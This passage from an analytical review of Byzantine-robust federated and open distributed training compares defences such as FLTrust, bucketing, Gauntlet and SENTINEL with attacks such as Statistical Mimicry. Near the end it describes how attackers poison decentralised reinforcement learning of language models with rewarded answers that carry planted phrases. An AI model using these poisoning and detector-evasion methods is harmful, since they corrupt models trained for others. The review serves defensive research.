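The third score lowers the rating of a phone with a poor connection, regardless of who owns it. The server combines the scores with weights that change during training. It emphasizes anomalies early on, because honest updates still vary a lot, and consistency later. The server fully counts clients scoring above a threshold, partly counts those between half the threshold and the threshold, and excludes the rest. The threshold rises as the model stabilizes and falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server doesn't exclude too many at once.

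A client also gains 0.05 for each good round and loses 0.15 for each bad one. Younesi and colleagues argue that this stops attackers from alternating between good and bad behaviour, but it does so only if they attack in more than a quarter of rounds. Three good rounds make up for one bad one, so a client that attacks in exactly a quarter of its rounds keeps the same reputation, and one that attacks in a fifth of them gains. The alternating attackers in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, just above that limit.

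As a harder test, they designed an attack called Statistical Mimicry. The attacker sends

(1 − α)*g* + α(μ + ε) + γ*d*

where *g* is the attacker's own honest gradient, μ is an estimate of the honest mean, ε is random noise and *d* is a direction that stays the same from round to round. With α between 0.2 and 0.5, most of the update is real. The noise keeps colluding attackers from sending identical updates. Only the last term does lasting harm, and γ is small enough that it doesn't show in any single round. XFED uses much the same recipe of an honest update plus a fixed harmful vector.

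The tests used 100 clients whose data differed quite a lot, and ten of them took part in each of the 200 rounds. The table shows FLARE's accuracy, in per cent, when 20% of clients were malicious. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Alternating good and bad rounds | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
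| *A Little Is Enough* | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

FLARE handled the first two attacks well. Against *A Little Is Enough*, the model nearly failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although the abstract lists this attack among those under which FLARE keeps high accuracy. The attackers' updates could pass FLARE's test, and using three signals and a long record did not make up for that. Younesi and colleagues report that the rival methods generally did worse, so the table is not evidence that a simpler defence would be better.

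Most of the figures in the last two rows also appear, divided by 100, in a table of F1 scores. For detecting attackers, an F1 score combines how many attackers a method finds with how many of the clients it flags are malicious. But the table gives a score of 0.958 for a run with no attackers to detect, so the scores probably describe the model's performance rather than the detection of malicious clients. That would explain why they match the accuracies.

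Removing parts of FLARE clearly reduced accuracy under simpler attacks. When 30% of clients sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.1% for the full system, which can give clients partial weight, and 76.7% for a version that could only accept or exclude each client. Partial weights were the most useful component on average, ahead of combining several scores. This is consistent with the trouble that rating filters have with cut-offs.

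### Records and privacy

All these schemes require access to each client's update. Many federated systems are designed to prevent this because an update can reveal something about the client's data. In secure aggregation, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients' updates are 1.0 and 1.2 and their shared number is 7, they send 8.0 and −5.8. The server can add these to get the correct total of 2.2 without learning either update.

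Such a server cannot compute a client's similarity to the average, count its accepted parameters or check whether five clients sent the same update. It is like a rating site that has a hotel's average score but no record of who gave which score. Knowing who took part doesn't help, because the server has nothing to enter in each client's record. Cryptographic methods can apply some robust rules to hidden updates, but Younesi and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for large systems.

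FLARE instead lets the server see individual updates after each client has shortened its own to a maximum length *C* and added random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each parameter. A larger σ gives more privacy. Younesi and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about two points when they removed the privacy protection, and they conclude that privacy and robustness are compatible in their design. The result is surprising because noise should make attackers harder to recognise.

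It is also hard to reconcile with the size of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 11.2 million parameters. Even with σ = 0.01, which gives very little privacy, the noise in a whole update would be about 33 times as long as the update. Two updates that were identical before the noise would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, so the consistency score would have almost nothing to measure.

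## Honest clients whose data differ

Many of the guarantees described so far assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In practice, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly. Their honest updates will then differ no matter how many examples each client averages over. A defence that looks for outliers penalises honest clients with unusual data, and the wider spread of honest updates makes malicious ones harder to detect.

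### Two clients with a rare class

Suppose ten honest clients train an image classifier. Eight have images of common classes only, and two also have images of a rare class. For a parameter that matters mainly for the rare class, the eight send changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other two send 4.9 and 5.1. The server cannot verify that all ten are honest, so it guards against two attackers.

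| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, two values from each end | 0.08 |
| Krum | 0.00 |

The robust rules move the parameter by at most a tenth as much as the average does, so the model hardly learns the rare class. A more sophisticated rule would not help much because, as Chen and colleagues' argument implies, any rule that withstands two attackers has to follow the other eight clients when they agree.

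The rare clients also make attacks easier. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's min-max attackers would have to stay between −0.3 and 0.2 if only the eight common clients were present, but the two rare clients let them go up to 5.1.

### An error that no rule can remove

Suppose a fraction δ of the clients are attackers, and the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean is at most ζ². Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, for any algorithm, there are bowl-shaped losses on which the final model's squared gradient norm is at least of order δζ².

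The proof constructs two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose in both cases eight of ten clients report the gradient μ*x*, which pulls the parameter *x* towards 0, and two report μ*x* − 5, which pulls it towards 5/μ.

- In one world, all ten clients are honest. The average gradient is μ*x* − 1, so the best value of *x* is 1/μ.
- In the other, the two unusual clients are attackers who pretend to have such data. The best value is 0.

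The server receives the same reports in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. Its safest choice is halfway, at 0.5/μ, where the gradient has length 0.5 in either world. Any other answer gives a longer gradient in one of them.

A server could get around the same researchers' earlier theorem by using client momentum or a record of each client to distinguish the theorem's two problems. Neither helps here, because an honest client with rare data sends unusual updates in every round, and so does an attacker who imitates one. More training doesn't help either, because the proof holds even if the server knows each client's whole reported loss function.

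Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that honest clients disagree less as the model improves. They require the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean to be at most *B*² times the squared length of that mean. The mean gradient is zero at the best model, so every honest client's gradient must be zero there too, and one model suits them all. Training can then reach the optimum despite attackers if *B*² < 1/(60*c*δ), where *c* is a constant of the aggregation rule.

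They argue that large neural networks usually meet the condition because they have enough parameters to fit all the data. But with 10% attackers and *c* = 1, *B*² must be below 1/6, which allows little disagreement. They reply that one can always lower *B*² by also allowing a fixed disagreement ζ², but this brings back the error of order δζ². The condition also fails if clients label the same example differently, as Chu and colleagues' volunteers did with pages about COVID-19.

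### Bucketing

Common aggregation rules do much worse than the limit requires. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on data in which each class was rarer than the one before. When the clients held random mixtures of the classes, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, accuracy under the median rule fell to 80.4%, roughly what a model gets from learning only the two or three most common classes. Larger batches don't solve this, because they make each client's gradient more precise without making the clients' gradients more alike.

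The mimic attack exploits differences between honest clients' data. All the attackers copy the same honest client's update in every round. No filter can identify them by the content of their updates, because these match an honest update, but the copied client's data now count several times.

Their remedy, bucketing, adds a step before the aggregation rule. The server

1. shuffles the updates and divides them into groups of *s*,
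2. averages the updates in each group, and
3. applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages.

Averaging reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of *s*. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with heterogeneous data and groups of two. The tests without attackers used unbalanced classes, and those with the mimic attack used balanced classes and five attackers among 25 clients.

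| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped the three rules that needed it, although Krum still lost almost 40 points under the mimic attack. Centred clipping nearly matched the average in every test, which suggests that it clipped very little.

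Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable group size and client momentum, the remaining training error for Krum and the geometric median is of order δζ², which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters. They suspect this factor comes from how they measure noise.

Averaging clients' updates in groups lets one attacker corrupt a whole group's average. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two lower a breakdown point from one half to one quarter in the worst case. For example, if three of ten clients are attackers, random pairing puts them in three different pairs in two thirds of rounds, and they then control the median of the five averages.

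Bucketing helps most when unusual data are spread over many clients. If half the clients report +1 and half report −1, about half of the pairs average to 0, so the median is usually 0 instead of +1 or −1. The two rare clients in the earlier example gain little because they can raise at most two of the five pair averages, which keeps the median at or below 0.2. Groups of five would give them full influence, but the median of two group averages is the plain average, which offers no protection.

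### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing depends on a favourable random shuffle. In their deterministic alternative, the server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. Finding the closest updates takes about as long as running Krum.

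They judge a rule by the coefficient κ that Bareilles and colleagues later used for Krum, which compares the rule's squared error with the variance of the honest updates. After many rounds of gradient descent, the squared gradient is at most 4κζ². For the median, the geometric median and Krum, their bound on κ stays above a constant even when attackers are very rare, so the guaranteed error is of order ζ² instead of δζ². Mixing brings κ down to at most

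8*f*/(*n* − *f*) · (κ + 1)

which gives the best possible order. The constant 8 is costly, though. Using the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues for Krum with 100 clients, mixing lowers the guaranteed κ from 5.89 to 0.56 if there is one attacker. With ten attackers it gives 6.72, slightly worse than the 6.56 for Krum alone. Wang and colleagues state the general condition: mixing improves the bound only if δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which never reaches one ninth.

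In experiments, mixing worked well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them attackers, and extremely heterogeneous data. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across five attacks. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
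| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst result but improved its accuracy under three of the five attacks. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they overstate the final accuracy of any method whose accuracy later falls.

Mixing does not help the two rare clients in the ten-client example. Each common client's eight nearest updates are the eight common ones, so mixing turns all eight into 0. The rare clients' updates become 1.31, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all output 0, so the rare clients lose even the small influence they had on the median before mixing.

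With a third rare client, seven clients report 0 and three report 5. Each common client's eight nearest updates must then include a rare one, so its mixed update is 0.625. The median rises from 0 to 0.625, still below the true mean of 1.5. Mixing therefore lets a minority affect the median only if the minority outnumbers the attackers that the server guards against.

### Robust training and unfair models

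A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail one client completely. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) constructed an extreme case with six honest clients who train a small network to compute the OR of two bits. Half of each client's examples are (0, 0), whose OR is 0. The other half are (0, 1) or (1, 0), whose OR is 1. Five clients have only one of these last two inputs, and the sixth has only the other.

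Without a defence, the model was 100% accurate for all six clients. With Krum or the trimmed mean, it was 100% accurate for the five similar clients but only 50% accurate for the sixth. Overall accuracy was 92%, because the sixth client's mixed input made up only a twelfth of all the examples.

Rance and Svoboda argue that no detector that looks only for unusual updates can accept every client like the sixth and still reject every attack. If the task changed so that the rare input should give 0, a client that taught the model to answer 1 would be an attacker, yet it could send the same update. The argument does not apply to a server that has examples of the correct answers.

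The evidence from real data is more mixed. On census records, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by only 0.53 percentage points under Krum and 1.95 under the trimmed mean. It grew by 51.72 points under a defence that shortens updates and adds noise, but that defence also lowered overall accuracy from 84.8% to 75.7%.

Leaving out a defence does not guarantee fairness either. Rance and Svoboda designed an attack that lowers accuracy for a chosen group, here records labelled female. Under plain averaging, the attack widened the accuracy gap on the census data by 53 points, while overall accuracy fell by only about three points. Krum and the trimmed mean kept the change in the gap below two points.

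Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each split between four to six real hospitals or regions. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease dataset, that was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the training data. In the other two datasets, larger contributors tended to have less influence.

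Weighting hospitals by their amount of data can let one hospital determine the result. In a dataset of skin lesions, one centre held 53.4% of the images, so a weighted median always returned that centre's update. Small federations also leave little room for bucketing. Malkani notes that it is impossible with four hospitals and one attacker, and that pairing six hospitals leaves only three groups.

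Malkani also measured how much of an attack's apparent damage came from losing the attacker's honest data, by comparing each attack with a matching run in which the same hospital took no part. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked under rules that did not account for data size, losing its data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, while its false updates lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8. Wrongly excluding an honest hospital can therefore do more harm than an attack whose effect the rule limits.

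Some systems give more influence to clients that the model serves badly. In *q*-fair learning, a client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power *q*. With *q* = 1, a loss of 2 makes the update four times as long as a loss of 0.5. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that a server that sees only this product cannot use its length to tell an honest update from an attacker's. Their filter also compares each update's direction with a small set of trusted examples, and it rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from clients with high losses.

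### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, observe that giving equal weight to all clients that pass a filter can leave some classes under-represented. Their method instead chooses the weights *w*ᵢ and the model together, so as to minimise

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

where *f*ᵢ is client *i*'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero.

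In each round, the server takes a trial step with the current client weights and asks every client for its loss and gradient at the resulting model. It then raises the weights of clients whose losses are low and whose gradients agree with the overall direction, removes the clients with the lowest weights, and takes the real step. This requires two exchanges per round, but Parsa and colleagues report that faster learning makes up for much of the extra communication.

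In a digit-recognition test with very heterogeneous data, where 40% of clients reversed their gradients, the honest clients' weights soon stabilized and the attackers' weights stayed low. But reversed gradients are easy to distinguish by direction. An honest client with a rare class also tends to have a high loss and an unusual gradient, so the method may reduce its weight too, whereas *q*-fair learning would increase it. The cap on weights limits how much clients with common data can dominate.

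The guarantee is also weak when honest clients' data differ. Let *H* be the typical distance between an honest client's expected gradient and the honest mean. For 100 clients and ten attackers, the bound on the method's average error is at least 8.4*H*, even if every other source of error is zero. The theorem therefore constrains the direction of the step only if the true gradient is longer than 8.4*H*.

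### A model for each client

The limit of order δζ² applies when the server must find one model for all clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* drops this requirement for the last layer. In each round, a client fits its own last layer to its data, then sends the server only the gradient for the layers below. The server combines these gradients using client momentum and a robust aggregation rule.

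If the shared layers are right, each honest client can fit its data with its own final layer, so the honest gradients for the shared layers all approach zero. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* proves that the error then falls with more rounds and more examples per client, with no permanent term for differences between clients. The proof assumes that one set of shared layers suits all honest clients and that each has enough data to fit its own final layer. A client whose data require features that no other client uses still sends outlying gradients.

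A client can also mix its own model with the common one. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) finds that clients should collaborate less when there are more attackers or when honest clients' gradients differ more, and that full collaboration can be worse than learning alone.

Suppose a client can estimate a parameter from its own data with a typical error of 0.2, and the shared value is off by 0.1 because other clients' data differ. If the errors are independent, the client does best by giving the shared value a weight of 80%, which reduces its error to 0.09. If attackers increase the shared error to 0.3, the best weight falls to 31% and the client's error rises to 0.17. Using only the shared value would then give a larger error (0.3) than using only the client's own data (0.2).

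The client has thus limited the attackers' influence by giving up much of the help from honest clients. It also doesn't share what it learns alone. In the OR example, a personal model could give the sixth client the right answer for its rare input, but the other five would never learn it. And if a client's own labels are wrong, a personal layer will reproduce the mistakes, because the other clients' data no longer correct them.

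Rating sites face a similar trade-off when they serve people with unusual but sincere tastes. Suppose eight guests give a hotel 4 stars and two wheelchair users give it 1 because of the steps at the entrance. The average is 3.4 and the median is 4, but neither is much use to another wheelchair user. A separate score for wheelchair users would be 1, but three fake accounts posing as wheelchair users could outvote the two real ones. Outvoting all ten guests would take eleven fake accounts. The personalised methods in Zhang's simulation avoid this problem, but only for buyers with enough purchases of their own.

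## Judging updates by data in open training runs

In Zhang's simulation, buyers could check other raters against their own purchases. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives a federated server the same kind of independent evidence. They argue that careful attackers defeat robust aggregation rules because the server has no root of trust and has to treat every client as possibly malicious. Their server therefore collects its own small, clean "root dataset", which may have only 100 examples. Google, for instance, creates one by having employees type on its phone keyboard.

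### Comparing each update with the server's own

In every round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update *g*₀. For each client's update *g*ᵢ, it then

1. computes the cosine similarity *c*ᵢ between *g*ᵢ and *g*₀,
2. uses *c*ᵢ as the client's trust score, or zero if *c*ᵢ is negative, and
3. rescales *g*ᵢ to the length of *g*₀.

The new aggregate is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

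*g* = Σ max(0, *c*ᵢ) · (‖*g*₀‖/‖*g*ᵢ‖) · *g*ᵢ / Σ max(0, *c*ᵢ)

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Sender | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest client | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Attacker | (−10, 0) | 0 | Ignored |
| Attacker | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The plain average of the four updates is (−0.40, 1.85), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives (0.75, 0.22).

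The first attacker has no influence, but the second still pushes the model sideways. An attacker whose update lies at an angle θ to the server's gets a weight of cos θ, and the sideways part of its update is proportional to sin θ. If honest clients hold most of the total weight, the sideways push is proportional to the product of the two, which is largest at 45 degrees. Attackers can therefore turn the server's step away from *g*₀ but can't reverse it.

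FLTrust compares each update with only one other, whereas Krum compares every pair. It also requires neither a known number of attackers nor an honest majority. Cao and colleagues adapted the optimised attack of Fang and colleagues to FLTrust and gave the attackers full knowledge of the system. With 60% of clients malicious, the error rate on handwritten digits was 4%, the same as for plain averaging without an attack.

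### A small or outdated reference

The guarantee for FLTrust covers any number of malicious clients, but it depends heavily on the size of the root dataset. The remaining error is proportional to

σ₁ · √(2/|*D*₀|) · √(*d* log 6 + log(3/δ))

where |*D*₀| is the number of root examples, *d* the number of parameters, σ₁ a measure of the noise in the gradient and δ the probability that the bound fails. For the digit network with 1,663,370 parameters and 100 examples, this is about 244σ₁. The server would need about six million examples to bring it down to σ₁. The theorem also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a root dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. As stated, it cannot hold for very small learning rates, because the model then barely moves while the bound still shrinks by a fixed factor every round. The experiments are better evidence for FLTrust than the theorem is.

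A reference dataset can also be out of date. Suppose employees typed the root dataset for a keyboard before a new word became common. Let the first coordinate of each update stand for ordinary language and the second for the new word. Nine clients send (1, 0), and a tenth, whose user types the new word often, sends (1, 2). The tenth client's trust score is 0.45, and the server also shortens its update. The aggregate's second coordinate is 0.04, compared with 0.20 under plain averaging, so the model learns the word about five times more slowly. A client that sent (0, 2) would have no influence.

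The damage is worse if the old examples are now wrong. Honest clients that correct them get negative similarities, so the server ignores them, while an attacker who reinforces the old answers gets a high trust score. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the clients' overall data. To avoid the problem, the server needs regular new examples, including rare cases, but if it had plenty of those, it would need its clients less.

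A very small root dataset may also cause problems late in training. Once the model fits those 100 examples almost perfectly, *g*₀ becomes short and its direction mostly reflects noise. Every client's update is scaled to the length of *g*₀, so training slows down even if the clients' data could still improve the model a lot.

### Training a language model with strangers

Some groups now train language models over the internet with help from anyone who has suitable hardware. The training text is public, so participants contribute computing power instead of private data. Distributed-training papers call these participants workers or peers. Honest workers' updates differ less than those of hospitals with different patients. Excluding an honest worker by mistake also does less harm, because another worker can process the same text.

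Payment creates another problem, because a worker may want to be paid for doing nothing. This motive is more common than sabotage. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scores workers and pays them in cryptocurrency through the Bittensor blockchain, and reports its use in training a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

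A validator, which is a machine that tests submissions, measures how much a worker's update improves the model:

LossScore = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

Here θ is the current model, Δ the worker's update, *D* a random sample of training text and β a small step size. If the loss on the sample is 3.000 before the step and 2.990 after it, the score is 0.010. FLTrust scores an update by its direction, while this test measures how much the loss falls when the update is applied.

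The scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a worker whose behavior doesn't change. Three workers might score 0.012, 0.010 and 0.009 in one round and 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002 in the next. A beta score would need a pass mark, and no fixed pass mark suits both rounds. But the workers are in the same order both times, so the validator ranks them and passes the ranks to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

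OpenSkill estimates each player's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Players who finish higher than expected from their ratings gain points, and those who finish lower lose points. Ratings change faster when the estimate is more uncertain. The validator can use these ratings to compare workers it has never tested in the same round.

Ranks also discard how much worse one update is than another. An update that would ruin the model comes last out of five, and so does one that is only slightly worse than the other four. If the workers' prior ratings are the same in both cases, the last-place worker's rating falls by the same amount.

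### Catching workers who copy

Workers can read each other's updates, so one could copy a good update and submit it as its own. Gauntlet assigns each worker its own portion of text in every round. The validator computes the LossScore on that portion and on other text, then records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. It multiplies the worker's rating by a running average of these results.

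An honest worker whose update helps its assigned text more than other text in 80% of tests averages 0.6. A copier has never trained on its assigned text, so it averages about zero and earns little. However, if each new result had a weight of 10%, a copier's average would have a standard deviation of 0.23, so copiers would sometimes be paid.

The validator also runs checks that take little compute on a larger group of workers. They must submit on time and in the right format, and send two values from each block of parameters to prove that their copy of the model is current. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its former value.

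A worker's payment grows with the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score in the group. If scores were proportional to computing power and the lowest was zero, one worker with ten graphics processors would earn ten times as much as ten workers with one each combined. This discourages people from registering many weak accounts, but it doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care about the money.

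Each round of the live run combined the updates of the 15 best-rated workers, but validators could run the loss test on only five workers. Most updates therefore entered the model because of their senders' past ratings. An attacker can exploit this by earning a good rating first. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a worker can send one damaging update before its rating falls, and that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. They limit the damage by scaling all updates to the same length before averaging.

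Their simulations tested one worker that processed twice as much text as the others and another that had fallen three rounds behind. Gauntlet correctly ranked the first higher and the second lower, but neither worker was an attacker. They also say, without giving figures, that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine workers in practice.

### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone could join without approval, but workers were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors each, which few individuals own. At least 70 different workers contributed.

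In each round, a worker trained its copy of the model for 30 steps and computed the total change in the parameters. It then kept the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded them to two bits each, and uploaded the result to online storage. It saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's update. The compression made uploads more than 146 times smaller, so sharing updates took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training.

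The validator used Gauntlet's tests and ratings to select at most 20 workers per round. Before averaging, the system scaled the updates relative to their median length. The median is safe only if most of the selected workers are honest. FLTrust doesn't need this condition because it takes the length from the server's own data.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in a round and the validator used 16.9. The other 31% can't be read as a count of attackers, because Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept more workers active than the run needed, so that a replacement was ready when one dropped out. They say the validator also rejected updates that failed its checks, seemed to be of low quality or looked like copies, but they don't say how many fell into each group.

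The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. This is good evidence that open training can cope with slow connections and workers who come and go. It is much weaker evidence that open training can withstand sabotage. Lidin and colleagues neither staged an attack nor estimated how many workers were malicious, and if none were, a weaker defence would have produced much the same result.

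### When no worker holds the whole model

Most people don't have a machine that can hold 72 billion parameters. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into stages and gives each worker only one stage, so no worker has to hold the whole model. A worker receives the output of the previous stage, called activations, applies its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

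Krum, the median and Gauntlet's loss test all operate on updates before they reach the shared model. In a pipeline, a false activation goes straight into the next worker's computation and makes that worker's output wrong too, even if the worker is honest. The error may become noticeable only several stages later, so a check at the end could easily flag the wrong worker.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. Several workers run each stage in parallel on different text. Each verifier keeps a running average of their activations and another of their gradients, and compares each new message with the corresponding average using four measures of distance, including the share of values with the wrong sign.

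SENTINEL sets the limits from recent honest messages. If a quarter of the distances are below 0.9, half are below 1.0 and three quarters are below 1.1, the usual rule flags anything more than 1.5 × (1.1 − 0.9) = 0.3 away from 1.0. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the violation is extreme, and removes one violation from the worker's count after 100 clean steps. When it flags a worker, it notifies the later verifiers so that they don't flag the honest workers downstream.

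The main tests trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, with eight in each of 16 stages. Two workers in each stage were malicious. The loss is measured on text the model did not train on, and lower is better.

| Attack | Attackers found | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
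| Activations 100 steps old | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations with camouflaged noise | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Gradients with camouflaged noise | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues adapted the camouflaged noise from *A Little Is Enough*. SENTINEL prevented the attacks that would have destroyed the model, but it missed every worker that reversed gradients. A likely reason is that gradients scatter around zero, so a reversed one lies about as far from the average as a genuine one.

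They argue that attacks which escape detection have little effect on training. The effect is small compared with a loss of 11.8, but it might still be enough for a saboteur. A loss of 3.990 instead of 3.819 raises the model's perplexity, a standard measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by about 19%.

With three malicious workers out of eight (37.5%) and a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL found 87% to 92% of the attackers, and the final loss was close to normal. Between 8% and 18% of the workers it flagged were honest. Results were less consistent in larger systems. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model under an attack that used old activations, five of every eight flagged workers were honest. In a 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL found only 69% of the attackers.

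Attacker shares of 25% to 37.5% are high compared with what critics consider realistic for federated learning, but an open run that doesn't check identities could reach them. The assumption that attackers are spread evenly is more questionable. SENTINEL requires an honest majority in every stage, and the experiments put two or three attackers in each group of eight. If a run assigned 32 attackers and 96 honest workers to the 16 stages at random, the chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers would be over 80%. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a condition under which random assignment is safe, but with 16 stages and 95% confidence, it gives no guarantee for stages with fewer than 12 workers.

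The method also needs a start-up period with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests. Honest workers must run the first and last stages throughout. SENTINEL doesn't check the separate step in which workers on the same stage average their parameter gradients. A run could use Krum or Bulyan there, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that adding either rule did little harm to training.

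### Admitting newcomers to a split model

The same organisation, Pluralis Research, has run such a system in public. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages over 40 days. Volunteers supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the loss stayed close to that of a comparable run in a data centre.

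A single service, the Authorizer, admits newcomers. It checks that they are running the correct software package, assigns them to stages that are short of workers, and limits how many join at once so that machines with outdated parameters don't disrupt training.

Checking a machine's software when it joins makes casual cheating harder, but cannot by itself guarantee what the machine will send later, because its owner still controls the hardware. Assigning new machines to the stages that are short of them is efficient, but it could let an attacker who registers many machines at the right moment gain a majority in one stage. The Authorizer is also a single point of trust.

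Avraham and colleagues present it as an advantage that no participant holds the complete model, since nobody can take it and leave. But a participant with only one stage also cannot run the model to look for unwanted behaviour. That takes someone who can assemble all the stages, such as an operator with access to the checkpoints that Pluralis's services save.

### Correct answers that carry something else

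After learning from text, many language models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In decentralised reinforcement learning, participants can share their models' answers instead of gradients, which takes very little bandwidth. Each participant then scores the answers and updates its own model.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, show that this form of testing is easy to fool. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct and in the right format. An attacker can send a correct solution that also contains an irrelevant phrase, a false calculation or a reference to suspicious software. Because the solution earns a full reward, training reinforces every part of it. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest participants' models soon added the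 attacker's phrase to almost all their answers.

One defence has each participant check whether its own model could plausibly have written an answer. This works only if everyone has the same model, and in tests it missed the false calculation, which a model might produce by chance. Another defence uses a separate language model to read each answer and reject suspicious ones. It stopped the planted phrase and the suspicious software, and honest models eventually unlearned the false calculation. However, in a separate test it rejected about a quarter of good solutions.

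Neither defence stopped answers that were correct but needlessly long, and training on them would make the model more expensive to run. Blagoev and colleagues point out that their attackers did not try to deceive the judge. When the researchers wrote the paper, they knew of no active system of this kind that paid its participants.

They considered filtering out answers with unusual rewards but rejected the idea because, early in training, a rare correct answer is an outlier that the model needs in order to improve.

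### Buying the product

FLTrust works like a rating site that sends its own inspector to a hotel and trusts reviewers according to how well they agree with the inspector. An inspector who can climb stairs may not notice the steps at the entrance, and the site would give little weight to wheelchair users who complain about them. If the inspector last visited before a renovation, recent guests will seem unreliable.

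Gauntlet's loss test goes further by measuring how each contribution affects the model. Rating sites have no equivalent, because a review doesn't change the product it rates. The test can also be repeated thousands of times with little compute, whereas a rating site couldn't afford to buy every product it lists to check its reviews.

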